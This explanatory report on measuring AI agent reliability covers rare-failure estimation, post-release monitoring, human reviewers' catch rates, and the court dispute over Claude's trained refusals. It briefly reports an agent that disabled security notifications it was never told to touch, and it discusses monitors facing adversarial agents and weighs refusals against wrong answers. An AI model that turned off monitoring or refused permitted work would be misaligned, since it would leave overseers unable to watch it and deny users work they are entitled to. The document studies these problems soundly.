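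This method, known as importance sampling, estimates the risk of one query at a time, so it could supply the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues need. But it can miss kinds of harmful reply that the unsafe version seldom gives. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) steers sampling towards the internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) that lead to the rare event. This requires access to the inside of the model, so an airline that rents its model from a developer could not do it.

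### What monitoring after release adds

Monitoring in real use avoids several of these problems because it covers the current system, the real mix of cases and any adversaries who appear. It also lets developers check their forecasts. Williams and colleagues found their 21-fold error by using the same grading before and after release.

Monitoring reveals a change sooner when it catches more failures. If the refund agent's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, its mistakes go from about 10 to 30 a day, and an airline that detected them all would notice at once. An airline that checked 100 random requests a day would find about three mistakes a month before the change and nine after it, so it would need roughly a month to be fairly sure that the rate had risen. It would also have to check the actual records, because most of the failed attempts Li and colleagues studied ended with a normal closing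 message.

OpenAI lists further limits. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next. An agent can also interfere with the monitoring. At OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security notifications and turned them off.

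Monitoring prevents harm only if someone can act on the results. In another of Singh's simulations, a monitor that could permanently withdraw an agent's permission to work cut security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, even though the adversary knew how the monitor worked. The agents also completed fewer tasks, because some had lost their permission. Some violations remained partly because a monitor that counts failures can react only after some have happened.

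An airline can tolerate a few wrong refunds while it gathers evidence, but the first failure at the chemical plant releases gas. The plant's owners would have to watch for earlier signs, such as dangerous commands that the safety valve stopped. For language models, Jones and colleagues similarly propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries, so that a developer can see the risk rising before any reply does harm.

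## What human oversight adds to reliability

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, because reviewers may be overworked, poorly informed or brought in at the wrong point. People who say that a model is too unreliable to run alone usually take it for granted that a person overseeing it will catch its failures.

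### What a supervised record measures

Suppose an airline's AI agent gets 20 of 1,000 refund requests wrong, and a human reviewer catches 18 of those mistakes before any money moves. Two mistakes reach customers, so the supervised failure rate is 0.2%, which just meets the airline's requirement. Without the reviewer, the rate would be 2%.

In general, the supervised failure rate is

s = p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × w

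where p is the agent's own failure rate, c is the share of its failures that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w is the share of its correct results that the reviewer spoils. Here p is 2%, c is 90% and w is 0. But an agent that fails on only 0.25% of requests, with a reviewer who catches only a fifth of its mistakes, also has a supervised rate of 0.2%. The airline would see the same number of complaints in both cases. Removing the reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes would multiply failures by ten, while removing the one who catches 20% would increase them by a quarter.

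A clean record under supervision can be better evidence of the reviewer's reliability than of the agent's. By the zero-failure bound, 1,500 supervised refunds without a mistake rule out a supervised failure rate above 0.2%. But if the reviewer catches 90% of the agent's mistakes, the agent alone could still make mistakes on up to 2% of refunds.

To tell the two apart, the airline has to log the agent's original proposal, the reviewer's decision and any changes the reviewer made. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) suggests also recording whether reviewers inspected the evidence and how often they accepted incorrect claims. To count those incorrect claims, someone else has to check a sample of the approved results, because the reviewer's log contains only the mistakes the reviewer noticed.

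Random checks are a slow way to find missed mistakes. If two mistakes remain among 982 approved refunds, a sample of 100 has only about a 20% chance of including at least one. The airline could estimate the reviewer's catch rate more quickly by planting known mistakes. If the reviewer caught 45 of 50, the true rate would probably be between 78% and 97%. The planted mistakes would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and a reviewer who saw many of them might become unusually alert.

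The airline can learn the agent's unsupervised failure rate from these logs only if the review comes at the end of the task. When a person steps in halfway through a long task, nobody sees what the agent would have done next. The airline would have to run the agent on test cases without human help to find out.

### How often reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes, is one reason reviewers miss mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Each person completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the checks despite a hidden error in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

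Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

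Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed half of the hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. This is only suggestive, because the numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty. People reviewing a reliable agent might well be less alert than these participants, since four of the six tasks contained errors, whereas an agent with a 2% failure rate would make one mistake in 50 results. Hidden errors are also more relevant than visible ones, since most of the failures Li and colleagues studied gave no outward sign.

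Evidence that appears to support an answer can make reviewers less careful. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then see a language model's answer with its sources and decide whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did.

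The published counts also show that the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer from the model, which was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). They reached the right answer in only 31 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, a catch rate of 34%, and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. In the formula above, p is 12.5%, c is 34% and w is about 10%, which gives a supervised failure rate of 17.4%. The result may not hold in a clinic, because exam-style questions suit language models and these physicians had no patient to examine, but it does show that adding a qualified person can make a system less reliable.

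*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three other randomised trials with similar results, in which physicians working with a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone. In the earliest, from 2024, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

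Training may not prevent people from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those offered ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered correct advice, even though consulting it was optional.

Some studies have found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check carefully. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgment to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not make this more common, though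 it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI help in only 0.6% of observations.

Those low percentages are shares of all assessments, including the many where the AI was right, so they don't show how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. By the same measure, the physicians in the dermatology study switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one in only 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%), yet they missed two-thirds of the model's mistakes. To find out what its reviewers add, an organisation should look only at the cases where the AI was wrong.

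How reliably people catch AI errors also depends on their working conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make this worse by producing more material than anyone can read and asking for approval so often that users stop paying attention. It also warns that people who delegate work lose the skills they need to check it. It is a position paper with no new experiment, but it suggests that reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors over their first year than in their first week.

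### Human approval of military targets

Under the limits Anthropic proposed, the Department of War could still have used Claude to recommend targets if a person approved each attack. Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), filed by five advocacy groups in support of neither side, argues that this arrangement already endangers civilians. It says that Maven, the US military's targeting system, relied on Claude, and that AI has cut the time between identifying a target and killing it from days or weeks to seconds.

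The groups say human approval cannot be both fast and careful, because an officer who stops to examine the data behind a recommendation loses the speed that was the reason for using AI. They believe armies are choosing speed, and cite press reports that Israeli soldiers in Gaza spent only seconds on each target an AI system had selected, sometimes checking only that the person was male. They argue that approving targets this way breaks the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the likely harm to civilians.

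If the groups are right, officers catch almost none of the system's mistakes, and Anthropic's ban on full autonomy would barely change how often those mistakes kill people. The groups have evidence that some reviews are very short, but they do not say how many bad recommendations Claude makes or how many of those the officers reject. They also cite a study, described in a magazine article, in which 39 of 40 people followed faulty automated recommendations they could have checked. That result is a reason for concern, but the study did not measure trained officers at work.

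The most serious case in the brief is a US missile strike on a girls' school in Iran, which the groups say killed 175 people, nearly all children. They do not show that Claude recommended the school as a target, and they cite a report that attributes the strike to outdated targeting data. In that case, more time would have helped only if the officer had newer data to check. A reviewer who sees the same outdated records as the model will probably make the same mistake.

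Speed and care also conflict less for fixed targets such as buildings than for vehicles, which may be gone in an hour. The groups report that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,750 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Spending an hour checking each one would have taken about 73 analysts working around the clock, which is expensive but possible for a large army. The groups' point about scale is harder to answer, because if AI lets an army attack ten times as many targets with the same error rate after review, ten times as many attacks will be mistakes.

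### Choosing which results to review

If people can check only some results carefully, an organisation needs a rule for choosing which ones. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for choosing such an oversight policy and testing whether it works. They work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in customers wanting this kind of test. Their method, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), has four steps:

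1. The organisation defines success for one type of work. Success can include following a required procedure as well as reaching the right answer.
2. The agent does a sample of cases alone. Testers record whether each result was a success, what it cost and some signal of how likely it is to be right, such as the agent's stated confidence.
3. Using some of the cases, testers look for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target. For example, the policy might accept every result with at least 90% confidence and send the rest to a person.
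4. Testers freeze the policy and try it on cases they held back. It qualifies only if they can be 95% confident that it meets the target. If they change it after seeing these results, they need new cases to test it again.

For a policy of this kind, reliability is

R = (share accepted × success rate of accepted results) + (share reviewed × success rate after review)

Chatrath and colleagues applied READY to audits of medical records. One task was to decide whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent could answer yes, no or, if data were missing or the medical evidence was ambiguous, indeterminate. The team ran 16 systems on 750 cases, used 375 to choose each policy and held back the other 375. The target was 76% reliability, but each policy had to reach 81% on the 375 cases used to choose it, to allow for luck.

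The table shows seven of the systems. Accuracy alone comes from the first half of the cases, and the other figures from the second.

| System | Accuracy alone | Share sent to review | Reliability with review | 95% lower bound | Qualified at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
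| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | Yes |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Chatrath and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet 5 being better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. About 84% of the Sonnet 5 results that the policy accepted without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

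The exact amounts of review are an imperfect guide because they depend partly on how many different confidence levels a system states. A system that states only a few allows only a few possible cut-offs, so its policy may send far more cases to review than the target requires. Qwen 3.7 Plus matched MiniMax M3 in accuracy and had better discrimination, but it needed almost twice as much review for this reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and no cut-off met the target without sending every case to review. Chatrath and colleagues report these cases and recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

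The study's main weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right answer, whichever cases the agent sent. In practice, an agent sends the cases it finds hard, which may be hard for people too. The researchers recognise this and calculate how accurate review must be for each policy to qualify. Sonnet 5's policy needs the right answer in at least 67.7% of reviewed cases, and GPT-5.4's in at least 80.5%.

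Reviewers like those in the coding experiment might not reach those levels. If the agents were as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, Sonnet 5 answered about 46% of its reviewed cases correctly before review, and GPT-5.4 about 65%. Reviewers who corrected 39% of the mistakes and introduced no new ones would raise accuracy to about 67% and 79%, and both policies would narrowly fail. Clinicians may do much better on medical records, but a hospital would have to measure that.

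A target of 76% is also far below what safety-critical work requires. It allows 240 failures in 1,000 cases, whereas 99.9%, the lower end of the Princeton researchers' range for critical infrastructure, allows one. With reviewers who succeed 90% of the time, no policy in the study could exceed 90%, and a target of 85% required people to review more than 90% of cases for every system. Better reviewers alone would not close the gap, because even the best systems were right only 83.7% of the time on the half of cases where they were most confident. A hospital could not safely leave any large group of cases to them. The test was also too small to support a much stricter claim, since even a perfect record on 375 cases would rule out only failure rates above about 0.8%.

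READY is still a useful method because it makes an organisation state its target and its assumptions about reviewers before the final test. It can also set a separate limit on severe failures, which the clinical study did not do. A company that adopts a selective policy should keep checking a random sample of the results it accepts automatically, because mistakes the model makes with high confidence never reach the reviewer.

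### When removing the reviewer matters

The effect of removing the reviewer on the failure rate depends on the reviewer's catch rate and on how many correct results the reviewer makes wrong. The table shows four cases. The second uses the catch rate from the coding experiment, and the last uses the results of the dermatology study.

| Reviewer | Agent's failure rate | Failures caught | Correct results spoiled | Supervised failure rate | Effect of removing the reviewer |
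|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful refund clerk | 2% | 90% | 0% | 0.2% | Failures rise tenfold |
| Programmer facing hidden errors | 2% | 39% | 0% | 1.2% | Failures rise by about 65% |
| Clerk who approves almost everything | 2% | 5% | 0% | 1.9% | Failures rise by about 5% |
| Physicians answering exam questions | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17.4% | Failures fall by about 28% |

Removing oversight raises the failure rate a lot when mistakes are easy to see and the reviewer has time to act before they do harm. The increase is also larger when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. For example, a clerk who can phone the customer may discover that a claim is false even though every document supports it. In these uses, a good record under supervision is the weakest evidence of how the agent would perform alone.

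Human review does little to lower the failure rate if reviewers see only the agent's own summary, have a few seconds for each decision, or receive the wrong cases. A company that removes these reviewers therefore loses little protection. If the failure rate was already too high with review, the company needs to improve the review or stop using the agent for that work, because the rate would be about as high without it.

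A large relative change can also be small in absolute terms. If an agent fails once in 100,000 actions and a reviewer catches nine in ten failures, removing the reviewer raises the rate of uncaught failures from one in a million to one in 100,000. An airline could ignore that increase for $50 refunds, but at the chemical plant it would mean ten times as many gas leaks.

Average rates also leave out a reviewer's ability to stop a mistake that keeps recurring. A reviewer with an independent 39% chance of noticing each instance has a 92% chance of noticing at least one of the first five, and can then pause the agent. Without a reviewer, every copy of the agent could repeat the mistake for thousands of requests before a customer complained. An airline that wants to remove its reviewers could start by removing them from a random share of small refunds, have someone check those the next day, and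 keep a person or an automatic alarm to detect sudden changes in the rest.

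## Testing reliability when people disagree about values

A clerk can correct an AI agent's mistakes only if the airline has decided what counts as a mistake, and people may disagree about that. For example, the airline may be satisfied when its agent passes a difficult claim to a clerk, while the customer who then waits three days thinks the agent has failed.

Part of a reliability test can be neutral between people who disagree about values. Once people have set the specification, the mix of cases and the severity of each kind of failure, a model's failure rate and the total harm from its failures are matters of fact. Testers with opposite politics should get the same answer, apart from sampling error. People's values affect how they set those three things and the highest failure rate they will accept, which depends on how much loss they will tolerate.

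### Whether a refusal is a failure

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 lawful requests. The model does 970 correctly, refuses 20 and does 10 wrongly. A commander who wants every lawful request carried out counts the refusals as failures and puts the success rate at 97%. The developer, who trained the model to refuse those 20 requests, counts them as correct and puts the rate at 99%. Both accept the counts, and more testing would not make their rates agree.

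The choice can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose the developer removes the restrictions, and the model attempts the 20 requests it used to refuse, getting 15 right and 5 wrong.

| | With restrictions | Without restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Done correctly | 970 | 985 |
| Refused | 20 | 0 |
| Done wrongly | 10 | 15 |
| Success rate if refusals are failures | 97% | 98.5% |
| Success rate if refusals are correct | 99% | 98.5% |

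The unrestricted model is more reliable by the commander's count and less reliable by the developer's. They disagree about how bad a wrong result is compared with a refusal. Removing the restrictions replaces 20 refusals with 5 wrong results, so it reduces total harm only if a wrong result is less than four times as bad as a refusal. A wrong summary of a routine report may be little worse than no summary. A wrongly chosen target may be a family's home, whereas a refusal may only send the decision back to an officer. But if a refusal leaves a base undefended, it could be as bad as many wrong results.

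The harm from a refusal also depends on whether anyone expected it. A commander who knows which requests a model will refuse can give that work to people or to another system. An unexpected refusal in the middle of an operation may leave no time to reassign the work.

Some refusals are failures by the developer's own standard. If the developer meant to allow 5 of the 20 refused requests, its reliability figure would fall from 99% to 98.5%, and the two sides would disagree about only the other 15.

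The mix of cases raises a similar problem. Which requests a system will receive is a factual question, but how to combine the results is partly a moral one. If a benefits office's agent mishandles 0.5% of claims in English and 5% of claims in other languages, which make up a tenth of the total, its overall failure rate is 0.95%. An official who cares about the average claim will quote that figure, while one who thinks every group should get equally good service will quote the 5%.

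### What philosophers say about accepting a hypothesis

Philosophers of science have debated a more general version of this problem since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argues that scientists cannot keep values out of their work because they must accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never makes certain. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

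Decision theory offers a way to make this precise. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis costs A and wrongly rejecting it costs B, accepting it has the lower expected cost when the probability that it is true is above

A / (A + B)

The hypothesis has to be at least 80% probable if A is four times B, and at least 95% probable if A is 19 times B.

"The model is reliable enough" is a hypothesis of this kind. Suppose "enough" means getting fewer than 1.5% of requests wrong. An assessor who started with no opinion and then saw 10 wrong results in 1,000 would be about 88% sure that the model meets this limit. That is enough confidence if wrongly trusting the model is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, but not if it is 19 times as bad. Two people could therefore agree on the specification, the data and the 1.5% limit, and still disagree about whether the model is reliable enough. On Rudner's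 view, a tester who reports that the model is reliable enough has made a judgment about how bad a mistake would be. Testers who follow the usual convention of 95% confidence have also made such a judgment, perhaps without thinking about it.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and that whoever has to act can combine that probability with their own values. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes. A doctor giving a polio vaccine to children needs more confidence that it contains no live virus than a vet giving it to animals does, so no single verdict would suit both. A tester who followed Jeffrey would delete "the model is reliable enough" and report the 88%, so that an airline and an army could use the same report and reach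 different decisions.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argues that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis is 88% probable has accepted another hypothesis, that its probability is 88%. Jeffrey answers that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a claim about that confidence. His answer is more convincing for private beliefs than for published test reports. The 88% figure depends on the assumptions that the assessor started with no opinion and that the trials were independent, and a tester who publishes it asks readers to rely on both. If the tester also publishes the counts and the assumptions, readers can redo the calculation.

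Heather Douglas gives a stronger reason to doubt that scientists can leave value judgments to others in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argues that scientists have to make such judgments long before they report a result. In one of her cases, research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist has to classify even the doubtful slides. Calling one cancerous risks needless regulation, and calling it harmless risks people's health. The probability that reaches a policymaker depends on many such decisions.

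Testers of AI models face the same difficulty. Suppose that 8 of the 970 results labelled correct were doubtful, perhaps because the model identified the right building but gave a weak reason, or summarised a document accurately but left out a caveat. If the tester labelled all eight as wrong, wrong results would rise from 10 to 18. The commander's success rate would fall to 96.2% and the developer's to 98.2%, although the model's outputs were the same.

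In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence a scientist demands in such decisions, but cannot count as evidence themselves. A tester may therefore insist on more certainty before labelling a doubtful strike as correct, because that mistake could lead to deaths. The tester would be cheating, however, if they labelled a clear refusal as completed work because they admired the developer's policy.

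Jeffrey's division of labour is still the best basis for a neutral test, provided that testers take account of Douglas's point. A tester can report 10 wrong results and 8 disputed ones instead of forcing every doubtful result into one category, and readers can then count the disputed results according to their own values. Somebody still has to decide which results are doubtful, but that decision affects the outcome much less.

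### How the courts dealt with Claude's restrictions

The Department of War and Anthropic disagreed about restrictions much as the commander and the developer did. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, argued in the memo behind the company's supply chain designation that the Department could not depend on Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), one reason was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael took this as a serious reason to fear that the company might shut Claude down. The District Court for the Northern District of California notes that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

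Officials also had examples of actual refusals. PJ Media's pro-Pentagon commentary *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

Refusals by a model and later interference by its supplier are separate problems. Testing the delivered model can show how often it refuses requests, but not whether the supplier will interfere with it.

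On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the District Court ruled on a designation under Section 3252, a law covering the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt, but this safeguard cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

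Lin also examined a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic treated the refusals as a problem and worked with the agency to fix it, so they resemble the five refusals that both the commander and the developer would count as failures.

Lin held the designation unlawful, partly because Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk and partly because the government was punishing the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also noted that the official record contained no explanation of why the Department's own tests of each new model would miss hidden biases.

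On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. (Some accounts confuse the two sides. PJ Media reproduces a passage that credits the majority opinion to Henderson, and the summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the opposite of Henderson's view.)

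This second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law requires no bad motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot keep using old ones forever.

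Henderson concluded that "manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In Henderson's view, the law did not apply to a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

The two courts' findings about Claude are compatible, because Lin was describing the limits in the contract and Katsas was describing the restrictions created by training. The difference matters in a test because a model with no training against a use will attempt it, well or badly, even if the contract forbids it. Only trained restrictions could produce the 20 refusals that the commander and the developer disagree about.

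The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not establish that Claude is less reliable than other models. The judges had to decide whether the Department had adequate grounds for seeing a risk, and they could do that without finding out how often Claude refuses or makes mistakes. National Law Review observes that on the same reasoning the government could designate a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, even if the company had an excellent record of service.

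The majority did identify both kinds of failure. The judges weigh the risk of models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation against the risk of models "hallucinating inappropriate targets", in a closing passage quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). They conclude that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance these risks. This resembles Jeffrey's division of labour, in which the people responsible for a decision supply the values. But Jeffrey would also have someone estimate the probability of each outcome for them, and officials can win a case like this one without such an estimate.

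According to Courthouse News, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at the hearing in May that if the secretary feared future versions would contain restrictions he couldn't detect, he could decline to buy new models until he trusted his tests. The judges in the majority doubted that anyone could know enough about the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that it was "still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions also apply to rival models, so they are better arguments for testing every supplier's model than for excluding one supplier.

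On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the petition, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, the Department may continue to exclude Claude under the 2018 law.

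### A test that opponents could accept

A commander and a developer who disagree about refusals could still agree on how to run a test. One possible protocol has five steps:

1. Both sides write the specification for a particular use. The developer lists every restriction it has trained into the model, in enough detail for an outsider to predict which requests the model will refuse. Each result then goes into one of five categories: done correctly, done wrongly with minor harm, done wrongly with severe harm, refused under a listed restriction, or refused for any other reason.
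2. Both sides propose test cases and agree on the mix. Neither sees the final selection before the test.
3. An independent tester, whom both sides choose and neither can dismiss, runs the model. Two people label each result without knowing which company's model produced it. If they disagree, the tester reports the result as disputed.
4. Before the test, each side writes down the highest rate it will accept for each type of failure, how much confidence it requires, and what it will do if the model passes. The two sides may choose different limits.
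5. The tester publishes the number of results in each category and does not say whether the model is reliable enough. Each side compares the numbers with its own limits.

The list of restrictions in the first step addresses part of the Department's complaint. If the developer has been open about its restrictions, the commander can plan for almost all of the model's refusals. A large number of unlisted refusals would show either that the developer hid a restriction or that it did not understand its own model. Both sides should count unlisted refusals as failures. The list has to be specific, because a developer that listed "anything harmful" could claim afterwards that the list covered every refusal.

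People who disagree about values can sometimes reach the same decision in this way. Suppose the developer requires 95% confidence that the model gets fewer than 2% of requests wrong, and the commander requires the same confidence that wrong results and refusals together stay below 5%. In the example with 1,000 requests, the 10 wrong results rule out a rate above about 1.7%, and the 30 wrong results and refusals together rule out a rate above about 4%. The model meets both limits, so the two can agree to use it without settling whether it is 97% or 99% reliable.

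If the commander also required a refusal rate below 2%, the model would fail, because 20 refusals are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.9%. But both sides would know that refusals were the obstacle. They could look at the 20 requests and discuss whether to lift a restriction, give that work to people or buy another model for it.

Setting the limits beforehand stops either side from changing them after seeing the results. The limits also determine how large the test must be. If either side will accept no more than one severe mistake in 10,000 requests, the tester needs about 30,000 results with no severe mistakes.

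The Department already has some of what it would need, since it tests new versions of Claude before operational use. It would have to add an independent tester, set limits in advance, and repeat the test for each new version. Repeating the test would address the majority's point that Anthropic shapes future models through training.

Officials may object that this is too slow. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" with Anthropic over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use of Claude. That objection is reasonable when thousands of uses must be tested at once, but much weaker for a single weapon that will be in service for years. Secrecy is a harder problem, because test cases for a weapon may be classified. The tester would then need a security clearance, and the public would have to take the published numbers on trust.

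The protocol doesn't have to give a company a veto over military operations, another concern officials might have. Each side decides only about its own conduct, and neither needs the other's permission during an operation. If a model meets the commander's limits but not the developer's, the developer can decline to sell it for that use, and the commander can look for another supplier.

### What would remain in dispute

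The protocol cannot determine whose limits should prevail when they differ. The buyer and the seller can each refuse the deal, but people who live near a target and customers whose claims an agent handles cannot. If only the army and its supplier decide how severe each failure is, both may put too little weight on harm to civilians. A legislature or regulator could set a minimum standard on behalf of everyone affected, although its members would disagree about values too.

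Opponents may also distrust the model after it has passed the test. The government's lawyers told the District Court that Anthropic might "surreptitiously" train Claude to follow the company's own moral and policy judgments. A tester could find a hidden restriction that affects one request in 100, but would probably miss one that applies only in a rare situation the test didn't include.

For some uses, the two sides cannot agree on a specification. Anthropic objects to mass surveillance of Americans mainly because of what it would achieve if it worked, so Anthropic would consider a task harmful even if the Department labelled it "done correctly". No choice of severity weights would satisfy both. The District Court also recorded Anthropic's second worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Department should count that as a failure too, so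 a tester could measure how often it happens even if the two sides still disagree about surveillance itself.

A similar disagreement exists about weapons. Some people believe a machine should never decide to kill, however reliable it is. One argument, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes in *Killer Robots* (2007), is that nobody can fairly take the blame when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers did not choose the attack, the commander did not control it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so armies should not use such weapons.

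Reliability testing can weaken Sparrow's argument without refuting it. A commander who knows from testing that a weapon attacks the wrong target one time in 1,000, and uses it anyway, has accepted that risk. People already hold commanders responsible for ordering artillery fire that they know will sometimes miss. The argument is stronger when nobody has measured the failure rate, because a commander can then truthfully say that the mistake was unforeseeable.

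Another argument is that anyone deciding whether to kill people owes it to them to consider their lives first, and that a machine cannot do this on anyone's behalf. This objection applies however reliable the machine is. Its supporters must accept that requiring human control may lead to more deaths, since a weapon under human control might kill two civilians where an unsupervised one would kill one. They can reply that many societies accept a similar trade-off in criminal trials, where they would want a human judge or jury to decide guilt even if a machine made fewer mistakes. That reply works only if the person deliberates properly, so it does little to justify having an officer approve targets every few seconds.

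People who believe a machine should never choose human targets, however reliable it is, can still take part in a reliability test, because the results may matter for missile defence or for decisions that involve no killing. But they should say before the test that no result would change their minds about human targets. Otherwise their opponents may spend years trying to persuade them by meeting a reliability limit.

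## Capability and trustworthiness

A model can pass a reliability test that both sides helped to design and still leave its buyer unsure what it will do when nobody is testing it. This doubt leads to the objection that people throughout the debate about failure rates use "reliable" both for how well a model does a task and for whether anyone would be justified in depending on it unsupervised.

People who confuse capability with trustworthiness may distrust a model just because it makes mistakes, or let it run alone just because it is skilled. A new clerk who miscalculates refunds may still deserve a manager's trust if the clerk admits to being unsure and doesn't hide errors. An experienced clerk who never miscalculates might still approve refunds for friends whenever the manager is away.

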